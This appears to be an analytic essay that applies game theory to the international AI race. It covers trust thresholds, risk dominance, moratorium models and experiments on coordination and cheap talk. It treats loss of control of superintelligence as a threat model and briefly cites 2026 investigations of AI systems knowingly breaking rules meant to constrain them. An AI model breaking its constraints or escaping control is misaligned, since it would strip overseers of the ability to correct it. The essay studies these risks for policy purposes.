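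It also shows that abundance can make restraint less attractive if restraint means giving up the growth. Suppose each side values wealth by its logarithm, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose also that the winner takes 90% of the total if there is no catastrophe, and that a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10 on the same scale. The table gives the chance of catastrophe above which racing alone is worse than restraint.

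| Growth in total wealth | Both sides stop (r = 0) | Both sides share equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 1,000-fold | 25% | 1.9% |

A thousandfold expansion makes a complete halt much harder to sustain, because each side would give up so much by stopping, but it makes slow, shared development slightly easier. Anyone who combines the two arguments for restraint therefore has to say whether they are proposing a halt or slow, shared development.

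These low percentages depend on D being much larger than W, but that can be disputed. A catastrophe might kill everyone now alive, but a winner might be able to use the resources of the whole reachable universe to promote its own values, and by some measures that gain is at least as large as the loss. Few governments reason this way. A more personal argument is harder to dismiss. Superintelligence built soon might let an ageing leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying within decades. Leaders who come to believe that AI could kill them may well also come to believe that it could save them, since both beliefs follow from taking its power seriously.

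If W is as large as D and restraint yields nothing, the switch rises to a 50% risk of losing control. But if restraint mostly delays the benefits, so that r is 90% of W, the switch comes at only 5%. The objection is therefore strongest for people who do not expect to outlive the delay.

### When a pause pays even against a racer

A state that restrains itself may reduce the danger even if its rival races, because it may still finish first with a safe system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of two states that each decide whether to impose a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be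 safe.

In their model, a catastrophe can happen only if the state that finishes first has raced. The probability is then 15%, which they base on expert surveys. A state that pauses is slower, but any system it completes is safe. A safe win is worth 1. The loss from a catastrophe relative to a safe win, written here as D, is C in their notation.

Three other variables affect the result. The first is how much better it is to win than to lose. At the maximum, the winner takes everything and a safe loser gets zero. The second is the gap in capability between the leading state and the laggard. The third is technological uncertainty, σ, which in the equations determines how much speed helps. If the states are evenly matched, one that races while its rival pauses wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ)), which is about 82% when σ is 0.1.

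For evenly matched states, a winner who takes everything and σ at 0.1, the payoffs are:

- R = 0.5
- T = 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15D)
- S = 0.182 − 0.1226D
- P = 0.425 − 0.15D

R exceeds T when D is above about 1.6, and S exceeds P when D is above about 8.9. Between those two values, the states are in an assurance game.

| Cost of catastrophe D | R | T | S | P | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
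| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | Assurance game | 79% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Assurance game | 20% |
| 8 | 0.50 | −0.29 | −0.80 | −0.78 | Assurance game | 3% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Harmony | none |

Roussel and colleagues call the situations "strategic worlds". In Preemption, which covers values of D below 1.6 in this example, both states race. In Trust, between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. The RAND model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony, because in that model one racer does as much damage as two. In this example, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if both states race but 12.3% if only one does. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, that small reduction is worth a much lower chance of winning.

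The fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because it hopes to overtake the leader and has little to lose, since it would probably come second if it paused. Suppose the leader would win 88% of contests in which both states made the same choice. With the other settings unchanged, both race if D is below about 1.4, only the laggard races if D is between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause if D is above 3.6. A large lead thus removes the need for trust, but both states now pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, instead of 1.6 times.

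Both thresholds fall when speed or winning matters less. If σ doubles to 0.2, a racer's chance of beating an equally matched rival that pauses falls from 82% to 68%, and the Trust world runs from about 0.8 to 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 but a safe loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing, the Trust world runs from about 0.8 to 5.9.

The word "moratorium" is misleading here, because the model assumes slow and careful development rather than a permanent ban. If both states pause, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence, and each has an even chance of being the one, so R is 0.5. If a moratorium meant that nobody ever built superintelligence, and each state valued this no more than a safe loss, R would be zero and racing alone would remain attractive until D reached 5.7, rather than 1.6.

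Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium now seems limited, but they expect it to grow because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the government safety institutes that followed. These show that officials know about the danger. But which game they are in depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with winning, and the evidence doesn't show that.

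### Why the reasons to race may be reasons not to

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from the premises of people who want the United States to race and concludes that states face an assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. The first premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either premise, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should accept that a race is extremely dangerous.

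Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and only if it could defeat nuclear deterrents. A race to build such a system leads to three dangers, one after another.

The first danger is war, since a threatened rival might attack the data centres and chip factories that the project needs. The racing state could avoid this risk if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no competitor to race against. It could try to keep its project secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Rivals who can steal the research would erase the state's lead, but preventing theft would give them more reason to attack.

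The second danger is loss of control. A system strong enough to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would equally threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. The sudden leap leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and old methods may not work on a far more capable system. A race makes this worse by drawing researchers and money away from safety.

The third danger is domestic. The few people who controlled the system would have the same decisive advantage over their own government and fellow citizens as their country had over its enemies. They might use that advantage to end liberal democracy at home, even if their country had raced to protect it.

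Someone who expects gradual progress can reject the first premise and need not accept the three conclusions in this form, but also gives up the main reason for racing. The second danger follows most firmly from the premises, because the power that makes the system worth having also makes it dangerous to its owner. The first danger is less certain, because a threatened state might decide that attacking a nuclear power was even riskier than waiting.

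Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with a table that does not match their description of it:

| As printed | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the first number in each cell belongs to the row player, as is usual, a state facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is then better whatever the rival does, which makes this a harmony game. But according to the text, a state should defect if its rival does. Swapping the entries in the two mixed cells gives a game that matches the text, with R = 10, T = 2, S = 0 and P = 1. These are the payoffs from the first section's example, which has a trust threshold of 1/9.

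They also claim that the threshold falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens, so even very imperfect verification could support an agreement. This holds if the gap widens because R rises. But a lower S raises the threshold (in the first section's example, it rose to 50% when S fell to −7), and their first premise implies a very low S, because a state that holds back while its rival races may end up at the rival's mercy.

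An example of their own points the same way. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it does not, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction. It therefore builds. With these assumptions, it would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would not build, and in general the trust it needs equals the chance that its own project would end well. (Arthur Compton, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, took the opposite view when he recalled the fear that a test might destroy the atmosphere. He thought Nazi slavery preferable to any risk of ending humanity.)

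The other two dangers therefore matter to the argument. If a racing state had an 80% chance of getting past each of the three dangers, it would have a 51% chance of getting past them all, and would need only 51% trust in its rival to hold back. If its chance of getting past each were 97%, it would need 91% trust. The premises establish that the dangers exist, but *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't estimate their probability, so it is hard to say how good verification would have to be.

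### The case that racing is still dominant

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead killed at least 20,000 Iraqi soldiers and suffered 292 deaths. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its nuclear weapons. He fears that a dictatorship with such a lead could make its rule permanent.

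Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control seriously and thinks it is greatest in a close race, where neither side can risk slowing down. A country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety at a critical moment, but a country two months ahead could not. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because a state could break out of it quickly and being a few months behind might mean staying behind for good. He wants the United States and its allies to secure a healthy lead first and then use it to impose safety rules on everyone else.

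In the terms used here, he thinks the danger lowers P much more than T. If so, the danger may not produce an assurance game. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% when both sides race but only 2% when one races alone, with W = 1, D = 9 and mutual restraint worth zero. T is then 0.8, so racing is still better than restraint when the rival holds back. If the rival races, the best response depends on how bad losing is. If losing safely is worth −1, S is about −1.2 and P is −2.7, and the game is chicken. If it is worth −9, S is −9 and P is −5.5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The case for racing whatever the rival does therefore requires both that a lone racer would be fairly safe and that losing to a rival would be almost as bad as extinction.

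The equations of Roussel and colleagues give some support to the first claim. In the example where the leader would win 88% of equal contests, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if both states race and 5.7% if the leader pauses while the laggard races. A large lead lets the leader be cautious, but the risk falls only if the leader actually pauses.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would. They say Aschenbrenner assumes that Washington would treat safety as an important goal, but the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment. He also assumes that China would neither start a war to prevent American superintelligence nor resist effectively afterwards. They quote a warning from the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable,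 just as some people in the Cold War thought it "better dead than Red".

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes a second argument by comparing AI with overfishing and pollution, which begin as prisoner's dilemmas but can become assurance games. Overfishing destroys the stock, so countries gain less from cheating each year. Everyone can see the damage, and countries meet often enough to punish cheats. The paper argues that an AI race has none of these features. Capability does not run out with use, a rival's lead or safety failures are hard to see, and the first to finish may end the contest. Both sides would therefore still prefer to race.

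The essay concedes that a lone racer gets the prize only if it solves alignment, and that racing makes solving it less likely. If the racer will probably lose control, racing alone is close to the worst outcome, and the dilemma starts to become an assurance game. Unlike a shrinking fish stock, though, the danger may not become visible in time, so the players would have to learn of it through research and persuasion. Rendall and colleagues already cite some evidence of it, from August 2026 investigations into incidents in which AI systems knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them.

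Other objections concern what happens if only one side stops. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage and pointed to Alibaba's announced investment of more than $53 billion. This is a reason to think that P (both race) is above S (stopping while the other races), but that is also true in an assurance game. To show that racing is dominant, critics of a moratorium would also have to show that the United States should race even if China stopped.

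Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the case for racing in stages, adjusting a prisoner's dilemma at each step:

| Stage of the argument | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Racing no longer dominant |
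| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Assurance game |

The first adjustment lowers P to reflect five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, only one of which would be removed by solving alignment. Malicious people could still misuse an obedient system, a rival could start a preventive war, rapid disruption could bring down one institution after another, and competition could lead people to hand over power to AI bit by bit. But lowering P leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't affect the choice between R and T.

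They also give other reasons why T may be lower. AI may improve so steadily that no single step gives its owner control over rivals who are slightly behind. Rivals may also steal the model or sabotage the project. They write that AI companies' security reaches level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a determined attack by a major state. If AI did begin to improve itself very quickly, the leading state might gain a long lead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no state would dominate.

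They could have subtracted more of the danger from T, the payoff for racing alone, since their account of how haste harms safety research also applies to a lone racer. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability. And much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to develop further, which are of little use to a developer that is unwilling to stop. Aschenbrenner could reply that a country with a two-year lead would be willing to stop. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether a country that had raced to get ahead would then slow down than about how dangerous a close race is.

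Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because racing gives rivals a reason to follow and holding back makes them less likely to race. But a developer can have good reason to race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing companies and find that, above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

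## Why a better equilibrium may still be the riskier choice

Even when large shared gains or the danger of losing control turn an AI race into an assurance game, mutual racing is still an equilibrium. Two developers may both race even though they know a better outcome exists. Whether they race depends partly on how much each would lose by misjudging the other.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

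In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for rules that pick out one equilibrium in every game. One of their standards is payoff dominance, which an equilibrium meets if every player does better in it than in the other equilibrium. In an assurance game, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is always mutual restraint, because R is greater than P.

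Their other standard, risk dominance, compares what players lose by leaving each equilibrium. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, a survey of the theory, defines a player's deviation loss as what it gives up by being the only one to switch. When both developers restrain, this loss is R − T. When both race, it is P − S. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium and call the one with the larger product risk dominant. If both developers have the same payoffs, restraint is risk dominant when

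R − T > P − S.

Restraint is risk dominant when the trust threshold, p*, is below one half. A developer that thinks its rival equally likely to restrain or race should then restrain. In the first section's assurance table, where R is 5, a developer loses 1 by deviating alone from mutual restraint and 2 by deviating alone from mutual racing, so the threshold is 2/3 and racing is risk dominant. In the example where R is 10, T is 2, S is 0 and P is 1, those losses are 8 and 1, and restraint is both payoff dominant and risk dominant.

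If the developers have different payoffs, restraint is risk dominant when their trust thresholds add up to less than 1. One developer's low threshold can therefore offset the other's high one. Suppose the first developer needs to be 30% sure that the second will show restraint before doing so itself, and the second needs to be 60% sure of the first. The thresholds add up to 0.9, so restraint is risk dominant, even though the second developer would race if it thought the first was only 50% likely to show restraint.

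Suppose we know nothing about how much two developers trust each other, so each one's level of trust is independently equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. If a developer restrains only when its trust is above 2/3, both restrain in one case out of nine, both race in four, and one restrains while the other races in the remaining four.

Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance from a short list of requirements, one of which is that only the players' best replies should matter. This limits the argument from abundance. If we add 100 to both R and T in the first section's assurance table, each developer gains an extra 100 whenever its rival restrains, whatever it does itself. Mutual restraint is then worth 105 and a mutual race still only 2, but the gap between R and T is still 1, so the threshold is still 2/3. A large benefit from cooperation therefore does not reduce the trust required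 if a lone racer would receive it too.

### How dangerous a race must be before restraint is the better bet

In the RAND model, the trust threshold is the value of speed, v, divided by the shared cost of racing, c. Restraint therefore becomes risk dominant only when c exceeds 2v, twice the level at which the race becomes an assurance game. With the numbers used earlier, v is 16, so if c is between 16 and 32, mutual restraint is the better equilibrium but restraint is still the riskier choice.

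Abraham and colleagues write that once c exceeds v, mutual development at the baseline pace is "as stable as mutual acceleration". This is true in that both are equilibria, but one can be much easier to upset than the other. When c is 20, the 80% threshold found earlier means that a country should abandon restraint as soon as it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to race.

The gap can be wider in the model where mutual restraint means that nobody builds AGI, with W for the value of winning safely, D for the cost of a catastrophe and m for its probability. Let k be half the difference between winning and losing safely. A developer whose rival races can raise its chance of winning from zero to one half by racing too, so P − S is (1 − m)k. Restraint is therefore risk dominant when

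m > (W + k)/(W + D + k).

If W is 1 and D is 9, the race becomes an assurance game when the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%, as before. If losing is as bad as winning is good, k is 1 and restraint becomes risk dominant when that chance reaches about 18%. If losing is as bad as the catastrophe, k is 5 and the threshold for risk dominance rises to 40%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Trust needed if losing is worth −1 | Trust needed if losing is worth −9 |
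|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Persuading a government that AI is dangerous may therefore turn its prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game and still leave it racing.

Sharing the benefits of slow development does less to make restraint risk dominant than it does to make the race an assurance game. If mutual restraint is worth r to each side, the condition for risk dominance becomes m > (W − r + k)/(W + D + k). When r is 0.95, the race is an assurance game once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.5%. But restraint is risk dominant only above 9.5% if losing is worth −1, and above 34% if it is worth −9. The thresholds for risk dominance are higher because a developer receives r only when its rival also restrains, so r doesn't help a developer that restrains alone and loses.

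A promise to share with the loser would do more, if the loser could rely on it. Suppose losing safely were worth 0.5 instead of −1 because the winner shared some of its gains. Restraint would then be risk dominant once the chance of catastrophe passed about 3%. This is another reason to agree on how to divide the gains before anyone has won, although, as noted earlier, a winner has little reason to keep its word.

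In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, a race between evenly matched states becomes an assurance game when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but restraint becomes risk dominant only at about 2.9 times. A state that pauses still has some chance of winning, which makes the gap between these thresholds smaller than it would be if pausing meant certain defeat.

In the worked example about dividing a thousandfold expansion, with its logarithmic values, suppose that any race, by one side or both, has a chance q of failing and leaving both sides with what they have today. If the race succeeds, the winner takes 90% of the total and the loser 10%. The trust threshold then falls from 86% when q is 10% to 49% when q is 20% and 32% when q is 30%.

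Sharing beats a lone grab once q passes 8%, as before, but restraint is risk dominant only once q passes about 20%. If total wealth grows by only half, those thresholds are 59% and 81%. Abundance therefore greatly reduces the q needed for risk dominance, but only because a failed race would forfeit the growth. Losing remains just as bad relative to winning, since the winner always ends up nine times as rich as the loser.

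### What happens when developers learn by trial and error

Developers may repeat whatever has worked and occasionally try something else, rather than calculate thresholds. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed in 1993 that a population of such players tends to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run if experiments are rare.

Van Damme explains that more starting points lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, so chance events are more likely to push a population into it than out of it. For example, suppose 100 developers meet in random pairs and face a trust threshold of 2/3. If all of them restrain, about 34 must try racing at the same time before racing becomes the better choice for the rest, whereas if all of them race, about 67 must try restraint at the same time before restraint becomes the better choice. Both events are rare,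 but the second is so much rarer that the population will spend almost all its time racing.

However, the long-run result may take a very long time to appear. If each of the 100 developers has a 5% chance of experimenting in any round, the chance that 34 or more do so at once is less than one in a million trillion. In practice, a population that began with restraint would keep it. The long-run result is therefore a poor forecast for any particular race, and there is some reason to think that early habits of restraint could last.

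*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of reasoning to AI by modelling 100 developers who meet in pairs and race through a series of development rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions in every round. An unsafe one skips them and moves faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize.

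The developers learn by imitation. One compares its earnings with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(other's earnings − own earnings))),

where β is the strength of imitation. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the developer becomes ever more certain to copy whoever earns more. Now and then a developer also tries a strategy at random. There are three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's previous move.

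When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. If we set the prize per round at 1 and write m for the chance that a consistently unsafe developer meets with disaster, the payoffs are roughly R = 0.5, T = 1.5(1 − m), S = 0 and P = 0.75(1 − m). They produce a different game at each level of danger:

| Chance of disaster | Game | What the population settles on |
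|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Racing, which pays both developers better |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing |
| 67% to 78% | Assurance game, with racing risk dominant | Racing |
| Above 78% | Assurance game, with restraint risk dominant | Restraint |

Han and colleagues treat everything from 33% to 78% as a single "dilemma zone" in which regulators should act, because safe development yields higher payoffs but imitation selects unsafe development. But the zone contains two games that need different remedies. Below 67%, regulators would have to change the payoffs, perhaps with fines, whereas above 67%, reliable evidence about the rival would be enough.

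These percentages are much higher than those in the catastrophe model because a developer loses only its earnings in a disaster here. Its worst outcome is zero, no worse than losing the race. Han and colleagues tried a version in which the disaster also strikes the rival, but the boundaries for a short race stayed the same because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one already earns almost nothing. With five developers in each race, restraint wins out only above 94%.

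Conditional safety makes no difference in a short race, because retaliation cannot recover a lost prize, but it matters a great deal in a very long one. If precautions take up a quarter of each round's benefit and nobody catches unsafe developers, conditional safety becomes risk dominant over unsafe development at a 25% chance of disaster. Yet two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones until that chance reached 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, so their advice does not carry over to a disaster that would also harm the public.

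### What people do in the laboratory

Experimental results don't fully match either standard. In one early series, reported in a working paper by Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987), *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, and in a journal in 1990, players did not always reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Their choice between equilibria also changed when the experimenters altered the payoffs from a dominated option, one that a self-interested player should never choose because another always pays more. The proposed explanation is that players thought their partner might be cooperative and choose it anyway.

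*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data from eight experiments on simple assurance games, with 970 participants who changed partners between rounds and could not talk. In most of the games, the hare choice, which corresponds to racing, was risk dominant. In those games, by the eighth round, everyone cooperated in some sessions and no one did in others.

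Part of this variation comes from the size of the stakes. In one of the eight experiments, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001) had 192 people play one of three games for 75 rounds. All three games had a trust threshold of 80%, but their deviation losses differed greatly relative to the gain from mutual cooperation. In the combined data, 31% of players were cooperating by the eighth round in the game with the largest losses, 55% in the middle game and 71% in the game with the smallest losses. The 71% figure also includes players from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs. Two races with the same threshold may therefore turn out differently, and cooperation looks harder when the loss from a mistake is large compared with the gain from mutual restraint.

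Dal Bó and colleagues then ran an experiment of their own with students at Brown University. Each participant played 16 games at once on a single screen, for 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Mutual cooperation always paid 90 and mutual defection 60, while T and S varied from game to game. These are some of the results for the 70 participants in the main version:

| T | S | Trust threshold | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
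|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 10 | 53% | 43% | 19% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

Cooperation generally fell as the threshold rose, and the difference grew as players gained experience. But a threshold below 50%, which makes cooperation risk dominant, was neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to cooperate. In the last round, more people cooperated in the game with an 80% threshold than in the one with a 47% threshold. In the game with a 43% threshold, one session ended with more than 90% of players cooperating, while another fell below 20%.

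Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain this. Players behaved in much the same way in another version of the experiment, where they earned chances in a lottery instead of money, which was meant to make them indifferent to risk. But other participants who played a single game instead of 16 cooperated more, and in a game with a threshold of 62%, cooperation rose with experience to a high level.

The experiments support the general point that a lower trust threshold makes cooperation more likely. But they give no reason to treat 50% as the level at which rivals will start to cooperate, because students who play anonymous strangers for small sums have little in common with governments that have watched each other for decades.

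### Whether a promise to restrain means anything

The obvious remedy for a lack of trust is for the developers to talk. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk may be worthless even when both sides want the same equilibrium. His example has these payoffs, with his neutral labels replaced by restraining and racing:

| Aumann's game | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
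| Race | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The trust threshold is 7/8. Suppose the players promise each other to restrain. Each player wants the other to restrain, whatever they plan to do themselves, because it raises their payoff from 0 to 9 if they restrain and from 7 to 8 if they race. A player would make the same promise whether or not they meant to keep it, so Aumann concluded that the promise "conveys no information" about what anyone will do.

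Aumann's objection depends on T, the payoff from racing while the rival slows down, being higher than P, the payoff when both race. A hunter who will catch the same hare whatever his companion does has no reason to lie about his plans. But a racing developer almost always gains if its rival slows down. In the RAND model, T exceeds P by the value of speed, so the objection applies whenever that race is an assurance game.

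Harsanyi and Selten had given payoff dominance priority over risk dominance because they thought rational players could count on each other's collective rationality. In 1995 Harsanyi wrote that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to use risk dominance alone.

According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would work anyway. In an assurance game, a player who expects others to believe a promise to cooperate does best by keeping it, because R is above T. The promise is self-enforcing if the listener reasons the same way, but a listener who expects a lie can just as consistently ignore it. Farrell added that Aumann's argument is compelling if players choose their action before their message, but less so if they speak before deciding how to act.

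Experiments give some support to each side. In a 1992 study by Russell Cooper and colleagues, the safe choice paid 800 whatever the partner did, while the cooperative choice paid 1,000 if the partner also cooperated and nothing otherwise. Because T and P were equal, neither player had a reason to mislead the other into cooperating. In the later rounds, both players cooperated 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one of them could send a message, and 90% when both could.

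Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, changed the payoffs so that even a defector gained from the other player's cooperation. When both players could send messages, the share of cooperative choices rose only from 19% to 42%. Even after both had announced that they would cooperate, they did so only half the time, compared with 96% when Clark and colleagues repeated the 1992 game. These results are largely consistent with Aumann's argument, although the messages did have some effect.

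Charness got a very different result with payoffs of the same kind. He had 252 people in Barcelona play for ten rounds with changing partners. In some sessions, one player in each pair first marked an intended action on a slip of paper. Both players then cooperated 86% of the time, compared with 16% in sessions without messages. With the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' game, the figure was 84%. A message from one side may be easier to interpret than two at once, and a handwritten one may be more believable than one sent by computer, but he could not tell which difference mattered.

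Timing mattered, as Farrell had predicted. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, and everyone knew it, both players cooperated only 38% of the time. Only six groups played this version. Two ended up cooperating almost always, two almost never, and two were still divided after ten rounds. A government that announces restraint after deciding how fast to build is in a similar position to these senders, and its rival has more reason to want inspections than another announcement.

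Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time and kept about one promise in ten. Promises therefore led to cooperation only when keeping them benefited the sender, so a developer can rely on a rival's promise only if it believes the rival prefers mutual restraint to winning alone.

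## When developers disagree about how hard alignment is

In the models so far, both sides have the same estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues point out that in practice each side acts on its own estimate. These estimates differ widely because nobody knows how hard it will be to align a system more capable than its makers. A race is an assurance game only if both sides think the danger is high enough to make racing alone worse than cooperating.

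### A race with one optimist

Take the earlier model in which mutual restraint means that nobody builds the system. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss −1, and a catastrophe costs 9, so racing alone pays only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Suppose one developer, the optimist, puts that chance at 5%, and its worried rival puts it at 30%. Each then sees its own payoffs like this:

| Developer | R | T | S | P | Game it is in |
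|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (5%) | 0 | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Worried rival (30%) | 0 | −2.00 | −3.40 | −2.70 | Assurance game |

The optimist does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The worried developer would restrain itself if it thought the optimist was more than 26% likely to do the same, but if it knows the optimist's estimate, it should expect the optimist to race. It then does better by racing too, with a payoff of −2.70 instead of −3.40. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though the worried developer thinks that outcome has a 30% chance of ending in disaster.

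Both would still prefer mutual restraint to this outcome, the optimist by 0.45 and its rival by 2.70, which leaves room for a bargain. A penalty of more than 0.5 for racing alone would remove the optimist's temptation to do so, as would a large enough payment from the worried developer, due only if both hold back. If the payment costs one side what it is worth to the other, any amount between 0.5 and 2 turns the race into an assurance game for both. That game would be fragile, because with these numbers the two trust thresholds always add up to slightly more than 1, which makes racing risk dominant.

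Persuasion could also work. If both developers adopted the average of their estimates, 17.5%, both would be in an assurance game without any payment. But agreeing on the probability isn't always enough. A government that considers a catastrophe only three times as bad as a win is good will race alone at any risk below 25%, so it could accept the 17.5% figure and still race.

### The most optimistic developer decides

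With more developers, it becomes more likely that at least one of them will underestimate the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied the general problem. Several people can each take some action that affects everyone, and each will take it if they judge that it would do good. If the action is in fact harmful and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

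1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the paper's main example, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person deciding alone makes the mistake of acting 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody is selfish or biased and the estimates are accurate on average, because the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts.

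An AI race differs from this example in ways that have opposite effects on the risk. Developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are not independent. If they all made the same error, the chance of a mistake would stay at 16% however many developers there were. But developers do have selfish reasons to go ahead, and one that does so gives the rest a reason to follow. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

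They propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. Sharing evidence may bring their estimates closer. Where it doesn't, each person can ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of their model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, a person deciding alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two people, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1. By this reasoning, a developer that believes the risk is 5% while several competent rivals believe it is 30% should doubt its own estimate.

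The advice suits people who want the same thing. A developer that wants to win has less reason to take it, and a rival that wants the developer to slow down has a motive to exaggerate the danger. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, defends people who act without wide consent and notes that the paper concedes history does not clearly support its principle. That is a fair point about most inventions, but it carries less weight for a disaster that would kill everyone, because the historical record can contain only mistakes that people survived.

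### When safety research brings the race back

If developers hold back because they fear catastrophe, research that reduces the danger can make racing attractive again. Suppose both developers in the same model put the chance of catastrophe at 15%. They are in an assurance game, although each needs to be 63% sure that the other will hold back. Better alignment methods then cut the risk to 5%, and both know it. Each would now do better by racing while the other holds back, and the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

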